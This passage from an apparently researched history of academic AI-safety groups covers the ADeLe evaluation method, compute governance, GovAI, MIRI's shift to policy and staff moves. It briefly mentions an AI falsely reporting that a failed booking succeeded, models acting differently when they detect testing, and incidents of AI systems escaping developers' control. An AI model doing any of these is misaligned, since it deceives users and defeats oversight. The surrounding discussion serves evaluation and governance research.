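Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above", with a written description and three examples for every level. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, high school, a first degree and graduate study. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can answer correctly at each further level, so about one person in 100 would manage an item at level 3 and one in 10,000 an item at level 5. A question can be hard on one scale and easy on another. For example, in a well-known test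 for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for working with quantities.

The procedure then goes as follows:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reads an item and the description of one scale, reasons step by step, and gives a level. The researchers did this for 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings.
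2. The model under evaluation answers all the items.
3. For each scale, the researchers plot the share of correct answers at each level. At level 3 of natural science, for example, they include only items with no demand above 3 on any other scale, so that the model's failures there are less likely to come from some other weakness.
4. They fit an S-shaped curve to the points. The model's ability is the level at which it would get half of the items right.

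A simplified version of the curve shows how to read it. Let *d* be an item's demand and *a* the model's ability, and suppose that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(2(*d* − *a*)))

If *d* equals *a*, the exponent is 0 and the probability is one half. A model with an ability of 3.2 would then get these results:

| Demand of the item | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 60% |
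| 4 | 17% |
| 5 | 3% |

This model would score about 77% on a test with 80 items at level 2 and 20 at level 4, and about 32% if those numbers were reversed. Its ability would be 3.2 in both cases, because the curve depends on the success rate at each level and not on the number of items. The researchers make the same point about Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, whose ability in natural science they put at 4.3. It answered 62% of the relevant items correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest items would lower its score to below 40% without changing its ability.

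A model's levels on the 18 abilities form its profile. In a simplified example with four abilities, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The profile shows that the model will probably fail because the item requires 4 on the second ability, where the model has only 2.

### What the ratings revealed

The ratings first exposed problems in the benchmarks. One set of questions from civil service examinations was meant to measure logical reasoning but also required a good deal of knowledge and other skills. Several tests of reasoning about time contained only easy items. In a later online article, the ADeLe Team, the method's developers, compared what 14 benchmarks were meant to measure with what their items required. Nine did not adequately measure any of the abilities they were meant to. This result partly reflects a strict standard, which requires a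 benchmark to have enough items at different levels of an ability.

Larger language models knew more. Models that reason at length before answering were better at logic and mathematics, as one would expect, and also at picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. The result about other minds is less certain because it is based on only about 300 items. The two largest models in a family usually differed little in ability, so increasing model size seemed to bring diminishing gains.

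Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the ratings could predict success on individual items. For each language model, they trained a random forest, a simple statistical program that averages many decision trees. It used an item's 18 demand levels and its score for guessing to estimate the probability that the language model would answer correctly. They compared it with a program that used word embeddings, which are numerical codes for the words in the question, and with another language model they had fine-tuned to make the prediction.

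The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that the predictor gave a random item the model got right a higher chance of being answered correctly than a random item it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Items to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
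| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks the demand levels did no better than the fine-tuned model, but training the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a specialised processor for the fine-tuned model. The random forest's probabilities were also more accurate, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

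Their advantage in AUROC grew as the items became less familiar, as one would hope from a general set of abilities. Even so, prediction got worse on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of difficult and varied items, which more data could correct. But the leading models of 2026 also reason at length, so the method was weakest on the models most like them.

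### Can a language model judge what is difficult?

The whole method depends on GPT-4o's ratings, so Zhou and colleagues checked them against human judgment on 50 items for each scale. Three people rated each item and then discussed their larger disagreements. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement and 0.7 usually counts as good, agreement among the three people averaged 0.83 before the discussion, and agreement between GPT-4o and their final verdict averaged 0.86. GPT-4o therefore seems to apply the descriptions about as consistently as people do.

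However, the paper's authors did all the human rating, and some items were beyond their expertise. Agreement also doesn't prove that either side is right about an item's difficulty. Better evidence for the ratings is that they predict success on new tasks, which ratings unrelated to real difficulty could not do.

GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models, and its own results were the easiest to predict. Its ratings might partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular, but this effect can't be large, because the ratings predicted Llama 3.1's results almost as well.

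### Human categories for machines

Burden raised a deeper objection in his 2024 paper, warning against treating a category such as "language understanding" as a real thing inside a machine just because a test carries that name. He also warned that a test that works for people may not work for anything else. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test because it cannot read, though it obviously has some intelligence. The ADeLe scales developed from a list of 14 abilities that Hernández-Orallo published in 2019 with Karina Vold, a philosopher who was then a research fellow in the programme. They drew the list from research on humans, animals and machines, but the new scales define difficulty by how many people would succeed.

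The alternative is to discover the categories from the models' results. Factor analysis, a method that psychologists use on human test scores, looks for groups of tests on which the same individuals do well. The ADeLe Team points out that researchers who tried this with language models found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on which models and benchmarks they used. The analysis will not find an ability that nearly every model in the sample has, because that ability doesn't separate them. This matters little for humans, whose population changes slowly, but new language models appear every few months. ADeLe avoids the problem by measuring each model on its own against fixed scales.

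This is a good argument for choosing categories in advance, but not for choosing these 18. The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice matters little, as long as researchers check how well the categories predict results. But Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success almost as well as the full set. Good prediction therefore supports the general approach but doesn't show that a language model has 18 separate abilities.

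### Tests that become too easy

Many benchmarks stop being useful within a year or two because the best models answer nearly every question correctly. Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving out benchmarks on which models of GPT-4's level already scored 75% or more, and by giving the scales no upper limit. In principle, researchers can add harder items without changing the scores of older models.

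o1 correctly answered 84% of the items in the first version. Few items were at level 5 or above, and the best models still solved many of those, so the researchers had to estimate some abilities by extending the curve past the hardest questions. The team proposed a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10, and later acknowledged that much more powerful models and agents had appeared since March 2025.

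New descriptions will help for a while. But if each level makes success ten times rarer among people, the scale ends just below level 11, because there are only eight billion people. A problem that no human has solved has no level by this definition, and language models now solve some of these problems.

The ADeLe Team fairly argues that the best-known rival measure has a related limit, because a single number is too simple to explain why a model fails. That measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and reports the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. METR published the idea a few weeks after ADeLe, which has a similar scale for volume, and the team concedes that METR's paper was arguably the most influential on AI evaluation in 2025. METR's measure is also much easier to understand, and it tests long pieces of work, whereas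 ADeLe so far has mostly short questions.

### What the programme kept

*Nature* published the ADeLe study in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. Microsoft's *ADeLe* credits the method to Microsoft researchers working with Princeton and Valencia, while Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* says that Cambridge led the study. The 2025 version had 25 authors, seven of whom, including Zhou, Burden and Hernández-Orallo, listed the Leverhulme Centre as an affiliation. Zhou also listed Microsoft and Valencia, which may explain the different accounts. Outside partners thus contributed a good deal to the centre's move into language models.

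The programme kept its central idea, that researchers should infer abilities from patterns of success and failure instead of trusting a total score. Hernández-Orallo and the Cambridge psychologist Lucy Cheke worked on both Animal-AI and ADeLe. Work on Animal-AI also continued, with a third version of the software.

The group gave up some experimental control. In Animal-AI, researchers could build two arenas that differed in a single respect. ADeLe sorts questions that other people wrote for other purposes, and its scales are often correlated. If a model answers the question about Sally's marble correctly, researchers cannot tell from the ratings whether it reasoned about her beliefs or remembered the story. The atypicality scale accounts for this risk only through GPT-4o's estimate of how familiar the question is.

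Hernández-Orallo's recent projects continue the shift towards language models and the agents built from them. They include a data-science benchmark for agents; AgentGuard, a project with Microsoft Research Asia; and PREP-Eval, a protocol in which evaluators register their plans before running a test. Hernández-Orallo also sits on the scientific panel of the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models in Europe.

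ADeLe measures a model's capabilities but not its tendencies, which is its most important gap for alignment. A model may detect that a booking has failed and still tell the user that it succeeded. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the study's co-authors, describes an extension to such tendencies as particularly exciting and suggests using it to test alignment. Measuring tendencies will be harder, because a question usually has a right answer, whereas a model's tendencies can depend on whether it detects that it is being tested.

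### New Turing tests

In August 2026 *Science* published *The next Turing tests*, on how people should judge progress in AI. In the original test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine succeeds if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. The article's seven authors are Umang Bhatt, Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins, Cheke, Laura Weidinger, Thomas Griffiths and Stephen Cave. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement by Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), gives most prominence to Bhatt, who teaches there. Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and Cave belong to the Leverhulme Centre, Collins also worked on ADeLe, and Griffiths is the Princeton professor whose group produced some of the papers on language models in CHAI's bibliography.

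They argue that researchers gave up Turing's test years ago but still tend to measure AI by how closely it matches or exceeds a human being. They propose three other standpoints:

- *Diversity*: does a system have the right mixture of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role?
- *Partnership*: do people who work with it become more capable, or do they come to rely on it too much and lose skills?
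- *Systemicity*: is its use good for society as a whole, including people who never use it?

Diversity is close to the programme's original view that intelligence comes in many kinds and that animals, humans and machines cannot be ranked on a single scale. An ADeLe profile already describes one system's mixture of strengths, at least for written questions. Partnership and systemicity require different research, because a model's answers to 16,000 questions cannot show whether the people who use it will be worse at their jobs in five years.

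## Groups that turned to policy and teaching

A university group that cannot afford to train a leading language model can still work on the rules for the companies that do. It can study laws, chip supplies and companies' safety policies, and teach the people who will apply the rules. CSER, Cambridge's centre for existential risk, turned to this work, as did the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside FHI. Russell lobbied governments while CHAI's technical work continued. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which never belonged to a university, went furthest and gave up most of its technical research to campaign for a worldwide halt.

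### CSER before and after GPT-3

CSER was advising on AI before language models became important. In 2017 FHI held a workshop on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. Shahar Avin of CSER and Miles Brundage, then at FHI, led the report that followed in 2018, which Sandberg calls influential. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argued that AI would reduce the work needed for familiar attacks and make new ones possible. A fraudster who wants to write a convincing personal email has to research the victim first, so only valuable targets are worth the effort. A program that does the research and the writing removes that limit. No system could do this well in 2018, but language models soon could, and the argument needed little change to cover them.

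CSER and the Leverhulme Centre later ran a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility. It studies how AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects on society, looks for ways to influence those effects, and works with governments and companies to apply what it finds. It prefers measures likely to help in many possible futures, which probably made the arrival of language models less disruptive for the programme than for CHAI, whose theorems assumed a particular kind of machine.

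Cambridge researchers also recommended rewarding people who find biases in algorithms and creating a global "red team" of hackers to attack AI systems, according to the University of Cambridge's *Aim policies at ‘hardware’ to ensure AI safety, say experts*. These proposals concern how companies behave, whereas the main new idea after 2020 was to regulate the equipment they use.

### The case for governing computing power

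Developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", to build an AI system. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compute is the easiest of the three to regulate. The nineteen authors included Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER, several GovAI researchers, staff of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio. They gave four reasons:

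- Compute is *detectable*. Training a leading model takes a large building full of chips and a great deal of electricity.
- It is *excludable*. A supplier can refuse to sell someone chips, but nobody can take back an algorithm that people have already copied.
- It is *quantifiable*. Regulators can count chips and the operations they perform.
- Its supply chain is *concentrated*. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print their finest circuits.

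A rough calculation shows why a big training run is hard to hide. Suppose it takes 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run then needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips working for 90 days. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site needs about 45 megawatts.

Such runs had become common because developers kept using more compute. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) estimate that the compute used for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. That is about 4.5 times a year, or a doubling every five and a half months.

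The 2024 report describes three ways a government could use computing power to govern AI. The government could see who is building powerful systems, for example by keeping a register of advanced chips. It could give computing time to useful projects that cannot afford it. It could also enforce rules, perhaps with a digital "start switch" that lets a risky training run begin only if several parties agree. Some of these ideas were ready to try in 2024, while others needed years of hardware research.

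Governments had already begun to use training compute to decide which AI models needed more oversight. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses a systemic risk. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance?* defends such thresholds as a rough guide to which systems should get extra testing before release. Both thresholds were settled policy, or nearly so, before the report came out in February 2024, so it could not have caused them, but it explained and extended the approach behind them. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, while the European threshold remained.

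The approach has a serious weakness because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. If better algorithms cut it by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could reproduce the model in the example with about 3,600 chips instead of 32,000, and a fixed threshold would miss it. Developers also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, and this computation does not count towards the training total. GovAI has since studied what this longer computation means for regulation.

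In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues warn that controlling compute could bring new risks to society. An agency that monitors chips might learn about people's private work, and one that allocates them would have a good deal of power over who can compete. These dangers are smaller if the rules cover only the few largest projects, but falling costs will push regulators to cover more.

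### Teaching at Cambridge

In November 2023, Cambridge brought together CSER, the Leverhulme Centre and the newer Centre for Human-Inspired AI in an Institute for Technology and Humanity. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge* lists degrees including master's courses in AI ethics, human-inspired AI, and global risk and resilience. The global risk and resilience course, which is the closest to CSER's subject, began in October 2025.

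The degrees gave the Cambridge centres a regular place in the university's teaching, which FHI never had at Oxford. They also brought new posts. The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced six new faculty members, including two at CSER: Charlotte Hammer, who works on health security and infectious disease, and Alexandru Marcoci, who studies how AI affects social and democratic institutions.

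By 2026 Sonja Amadae, a professor of international and global history, was directing CSER, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People*. Stephen Cave was co-director of the institute and academic director of the Leverhulme Centre, where Rachel Adams was executive director. Avin, one of the main researchers in CSER's AI policy work, had stayed there since the 2018 report.

AI does not seem to have displaced CSER's other subjects. The centre still says it studies existential risk in general, and of its two new posts, one is on disease and the other on AI. This evidence is limited, because two appointments are a small sample and the institute's news for 2026, which is mostly about AI and digital technology, covers all three centres and not just CSER. Still, CSER added to its work on AI without making language models its main object of study. This was consistent with its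 earlier approach, since it had always treated AI as one danger among several and policy as the way to reduce it.

### GovAI's departure from Oxford

GovAI's founder, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016. FHI launched its Governance of AI Program under Dafoe the next year. In 2018 the program became GovAI and published a research agenda for the field. FHI researchers had already begun to study how competition might make AI more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety.

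In a simplified version, two equally able companies race. Winning is worth 1 to a company, and losing or a disaster is worth 0. A company that cuts corners always beats a careful rival, but its system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

| A company's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 0.5 | 0 |
| It cuts corners | 0.7 | 0.35 |

Each company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so both do, and each ends up with 0.35 instead of the 0.5 they would get if both were careful. Neither can fix this alone, which is the basic case for outside rules or an agreement between them.

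GovAI left the university in 2021. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* gives DeepMind's offer of a senior job to Dafoe as the immediate cause. Oxford said Dafoe could not hold both positions, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his university post. The group had already considered independence, because a non-profit would have much less administration and most of the group's members worked elsewhere. Sandberg writes only that GovAI left to escape university bureaucracy. The accounts are compatible, since the DeepMind offer explains the timing and the bureaucracy explains why the group did not look harder for a way to stay. Neither account mentions language models.

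A reader of the announcement objected that a group co-led by an employee of Google's parent company could hardly give independent advice on regulating AI companies. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from related decisions. When GovAI relaunched, Ben Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe had become an adviser with the title of president. GovAI also published a conflict-of-interest policy. It said its research would stay largely the same and it would do more to train newcomers.

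### What GovAI does now

GovAI at first shared an Oxford building with FHI, then moved its British office to London in April 2025. By the end of that year, its full-time staff, including visitors, had grown from about 30 to 40, and its research team from 11 to 17, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It was then as large as FHI had been at its peak, but worked on only one of FHI's subjects.

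Training is now a large part of its work. In 2025 it received about 18,000 applications for three-month fellowships and accepted 81 people by one count in its report and 74 by another. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. This figure doesn't show how many would have found such jobs without it, and a programme that rejects more than 99% of its applicants presumably selects people with good prospects.

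The research has moved from what AI might do one day to what companies and governments should do about existing systems. Some of it still concerns the old problem of AI companies racing each other. GovAI researchers examined and raised concerns about company policies that allow weaker safeguards if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model. Such a clause is reasonable for one company, because its caution achieves little once a model that dangerous is available. But if every company has one, the least careful company can lower the standard for all.

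Other projects try to estimate harm from the results of model tests. Luca Righetti of GovAI considered a scenario in which a language model increases the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reached similar central estimates, but all were very uncertain. The method is more useful to a regulator than a test score alone because people can challenge each assumption. However, agreement among eleven people cannot make up for the lack of data on such attacks.

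GovAI's clearest documented influence is in Europe. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. Anderljung had access to the drafting but shared the work with many others, so his role doesn't show which parts of the text he changed. GovAI also reports giving companies feedback on their safety policies, but the effect of that feedback is even harder for outsiders to see.

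### Russell and governments

Russell had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years before ChatGPT appeared, and he continued afterwards. For the first half of 2023, CHAI's report lists his speeches on the subject in The Hague, Costa Rica and Geneva, and his evidence to a House of Lords committee. Governments now also wanted advice on AI in general. Russell reports a Foreign Office consultation on existential risk in January, a meeting at 10 Downing Street in March, and meetings with a congressman and the staff of three American senators in April. CHAI had also hired a full-time policy fellow in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

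Meetings are evidence of access, not influence, but CHAI sometimes claimed influence too. In its 2023 report, it called Russell "instrumental" in getting the EU's AI Act to classify recommender systems as high-risk. The European Parliament's draft that spring listed the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, but negotiators dropped them from the final Act, which became law in 2024.

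The report also says that a CHAI scientist co-wrote a brief to the US Supreme Court on whether the law that protects websites from liability covers their recommendations. The court found for the platforms on other grounds in May 2023 and left that question undecided. The report incorrectly says the justices agreed that holding platforms liable for their users' speech was the wrong way to regulate AI.

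Two other cases are better supported. From January 2023, Russell met several times with officials of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, about revising its definition of AI. The OECD adopted a new definition that November, and the EU's AI Act uses very similar words. Many governments took part in the revision, but Russell was clearly involved in something that became law. In July 2023, three months after meeting Senator Richard Blumenthal's staff, Russell testified before the Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. More than three years later, Congress had still not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI.

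Russell's most public intervention was signing a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The letter called for every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell defended it on CNN, on American public radio and in newspapers from London to Beijing. No leading company paused. The letter probably made the idea of a pause easier to discuss, but its own effect is hard to judge because it came out a week after GPT-4, amid enormous public interest in ChatGPT.

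Russell later helped to found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and became its president. The association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a summit of governments there. It gives researchers a place to meet officials that does not depend on an AI company. Russell, who directed CHAI, was choosing to spend time building a second organisation for work that CHAI had been doing on the side.

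### MIRI's change of strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human machines as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it worked mainly on *agent foundations*, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason and choose, and in 2017 it moved to a programme that needed more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed".

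MIRI (2024) says that it began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to governance and public warning in 2023. Language models explain only part of this change. MIRI gave up its main research programme because its leaders had lost hope in it, and it spent two years looking for another plan before choosing one after ChatGPT's release.

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI gave two main reasons for the choice. The first was that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made them think that dangerous systems might need few further discoveries. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that human-level AI was nine years away. The second, more hopeful reason was that politicians and the public took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky argued in *TIME*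 that a pause was not enough and that governments should shut down large training runs indefinitely, and his article was the magazine's most-read page for a week.

MIRI concluded that its best chance of success was an international agreement to stop progress towards machines smarter than humans. It wrote that policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed". In 2024 it parted with its agent foundations team, after considering whether to keep the team as a separately funded group.

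In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. MIRI (2025) also reports that it gave evidence to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons and took part in working groups on the EU's Code of Practice. Some members of the US Congress told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking, but MIRI said it did not yet know how much action would follow.

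The institute's governance researchers wrote a draft treaty to go with the book, then developed it into a fuller proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe systems. Like the Cambridge and GovAI report, it relies on controlling computing power, but its limits are much lower. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about three times what GPT-3 needed, and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be registered. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The proposal also restricts research into better algorithms, because they would make any such limit easier to get round.

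To close the gap in compute thresholds, the proposal would require inspectors to watch thousands of small installations as well as a few huge ones. Governments would also have to forbid some kinds of research that need only a few people and a modest number of chips. The United States and China would have to accept these measures while each suspected the other of cheating. The proposal is useful because it shows how much a real halt would require, and supporters of a milder pause have rarely been so specific.

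In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a daily news and comment service. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), it covers jobs, privacy and other everyday subjects in the hope that readers will then take an interest in the risk of extinction. In *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, MIRI also called for the US government to lead a global halt. Its governance researchers had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. In October MIRI updated a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI, to answer people who say that China would never agree to a treaty.

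The idea of stopping had gained support by then. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or briefly pause development of the most advanced AI. Later that year, MIRI reported that the heads of AI companies and over a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown. Both positions fall far short of the ban that MIRI wants. They followed a series of incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control, and those incidents probably persuaded more people than any book did.

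### Whether policy work is a retreat

Critics argue that a group that takes up policy abandons the technical problem, which someone still has to solve. This criticism applies to MIRI, and some of the best objections came from its own staff and readers. It hardly applies to CSER or GovAI, which never had large technical programmes, or to CHAI, which kept publishing theorems and experiments while Russell travelled.

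Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in the institute's 2024 strategy update. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and do more experiments. She thought officials and company managers needed solid technical evidence about AI risk more than they needed public warnings, and that MIRI could help develop measurements for safety standards. MIRI's governance researchers have since done some work of this kind.

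A reader of the same update thought that MIRI had despaired too early. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. A field can look stuck until someone questions the right assumption, as physics did during the decades physicists spent searching for the ether before Einstein showed that they did not need it. This is a fair reply to the claim that alignment is hopeless, but a weaker one to MIRI's actual claim that success will probably come too late, because nobody can plan when such an insight will arrive.

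The most practical objection came from a commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, who argued that a pause is worth having only if people use the time, so the aim should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress in alignment. Another commenter asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor its former theorists. A staff member replied that MIRI still funded some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it (MIRI, 2024).

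That answer makes sense if other people are doing the research. Companies and universities now employ far more alignment researchers than MIRI ever did, so its withdrawal slows progress very little, while few organisations were asking governments for a complete halt. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on this argument. They think that people at their present level of intelligence should not try to align superintelligent machines at all, and that humanity should use a halt to make people more intelligent first. Readers who think that plan is less likely to work than ordinary alignment research have a good reason to reject MIRI's priorities, even if they share its fears.

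GovAI argues that some problems would remain even if alignment succeeded. In a 2025 paper on AI agents, its researchers and their co-authors give the example of a user who tells an agent to do something illegal. Alignment methods do not assure the people the agent deals with that anyone will be held responsible for the harm. The paper proposes technical systems to address this, such as protocols that link each agent to an identifiable user. Someone has to design and test such protocols before a law can require them. MIRI's treaty also depends on technical work, because it needs reliable ways to check what a chip is computing. In late 2025, MIRI still listed tamper-proof checks of this kind among its open questions.

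## Staff, money and computing power

Many people who worked at CHAI and FHI now study language models at AI companies, at other universities or at non-profits they started. Some of these moves are ordinary, since doctoral students leave when they graduate. The moves affected the centres' research only when someone took a research subject with them, or took up language models elsewhere while the centre worked on something else.

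### Where the staff went

CHAI lists 22 alumni. Seven are at Google, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, seven work or study at universities, and five are at AI safety non-profits. The list is only a rough guide because CHAI does not keep all of it up to date, and one entry still presents a job that began in July 2021 as new. The table shows some of the moves from CHAI and FHI.

| Person | Earlier group | Destination | Subject there |
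|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | FHI | DeepMind by 2019, later OpenAI and Anthropic | RLHF and alignment |
| Rohin Shah | CHAI, to 2020 | DeepMind | Safety of general AI |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | CHAI, to 2020 | MIT, 2021 | Assistance games, language-model agents |
| Adam Gleave | CHAI, to 2023 | FAR.AI, January 2022 | Robustness, human feedback |
| Dan Hendrycks | CHAI, to 2022 | Center for AI Safety | Reliability in unfamiliar situations |
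| Lawrence Chan | CHAI | METR, January 2023 | Evaluating language models |
| Anca Dragan | CHAI | Google DeepMind, around 2023 | Directing safety and alignment |
| Sam Toyer | CHAI, to 2024 | OpenAI | Model safety |
| Owain Evans | FHI | Truthful AI, by 2024 | Behaviour of language models |
| Stuart Armstrong | FHI | A start-up, by 2024 | Designs for safe AI |
| Jan Kulveit | FHI, 2018–2023 | Charles University, Prague | Interacting AI systems |
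| Lewis Hammond | FHI, 2019–2024 | Cooperative AI Foundation | Interacting AI systems |

Most of the researchers who left CHAI had simply finished their degrees. Toyer took a job after completing a doctorate. Michael Dennis, who studied how to generate training environments automatically, a subject with no special connection to language models, went to DeepMind in 2023. Hadfield-Menell and Jaime Fernández Fisac took their work on assistance games to MIT and Princeton, and CHAI also kept publishing about them.

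While still a doctoral student of Dragan and Russell, Chan worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit, on the inner workings of neural networks, and then moved to METR to evaluate language models. Russell's 2023 progress report lists two working papers by CHAI's graduate students, both of which Chan wrote with people outside the centre. One compares language models with humans at predicting the next token, and the other discusses alignment for systems trained by deep learning.

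Gleave also worked on language models outside CHAI. Only one of CHAI's 2022 papers on value alignment had a title about language models, and according to Gleave's CV, it came out of an internship at DeepMind between January and May 2021. CHAI's students therefore did some of its early work on language models at other organisations.

Dragan was a professor, not a graduating student, when she took leave from Berkeley to direct AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In a talk called *Optimized Misalignment*, she said she had worked on alignment at Berkeley for eight years, at first through robotics, and decided as AI systems grew more capable that it was time to "contribute alignment work in industry as well". She still held both posts in July 2026, according to the profile *Anca Dragan*, and her Berkeley laboratory stayed active. It received a gift of $775,000 in February 2025, according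 to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*, and she is a co-author of both AssistanceZero and the paper on Empower. CHAI had less of her time, however, and its students could study Google DeepMind's newest models only from outside.

The most influential person to leave FHI was Leike, whom Ough credits with helping to create RLHF after his time at the institute. Leike was already at DeepMind in 2019, when he supervised Gleave's internship there, so neither GPT-3 nor Oxford's hiring freeze, which both came later, can explain why he left.

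FHI lost more of its work on language models when Evans left. His small group was the part of the institute that had turned to them, and FHI could not recruit a successor. He continued the research at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley. Most of his senior colleagues kept to their earlier subjects, even after FHI closed and its staff dispersed. In late 2024, Ough found Drexler still working on AI strategy, Toby Ord studying AI governance elsewhere in Oxford, and Sandberg finishing a very long book on the physical limits of advanced civilisations.

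### FAR.AI

Gleave started FAR.AI, originally called the Fund for Alignment Research, while he was still a student at CHAI. *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research* lists its leaders as Ethan Perez, Gleave, Claudia Shi and Scott Emmons, another CHAI student. The fund hired engineers to work on projects that its leaders and other researchers had designed. Open Philanthropy recommended a $425,800 grant so that Perez could employ four engineers to work on misalignment in language models.

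In July 2022 the fund had the equivalent of six full-time staff, according to the job advertisement *Operations Manager* (2022). It was also trying out collaborations with Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley and David Krueger's at Cambridge. By the end of 2023 it had twelve staff, thirteen papers and its own computing cluster, and it ran a shared office in Berkeley for about 40 people working on AI safety. According to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it chose research that was "too large to be pursued by individual academic or independent researchers" and that for-profit companies had no interest in doing.

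The attacks on KataGo fit that description because they required a lot of engineering and computation, and no company would profit from them. Both CHAI and FAR.AI present the attacks as their own work, fairly, since Gleave led FAR.AI and Russell was a co-author. Gleave had begun studying such attacks at CHAI, where he showed that a program could make its opponent fail by behaving almost at random. The later study of KataGo's defences continued the same research. This is the clearest case of a CHAI student building a new organisation around a subject he had started studying at the centre.

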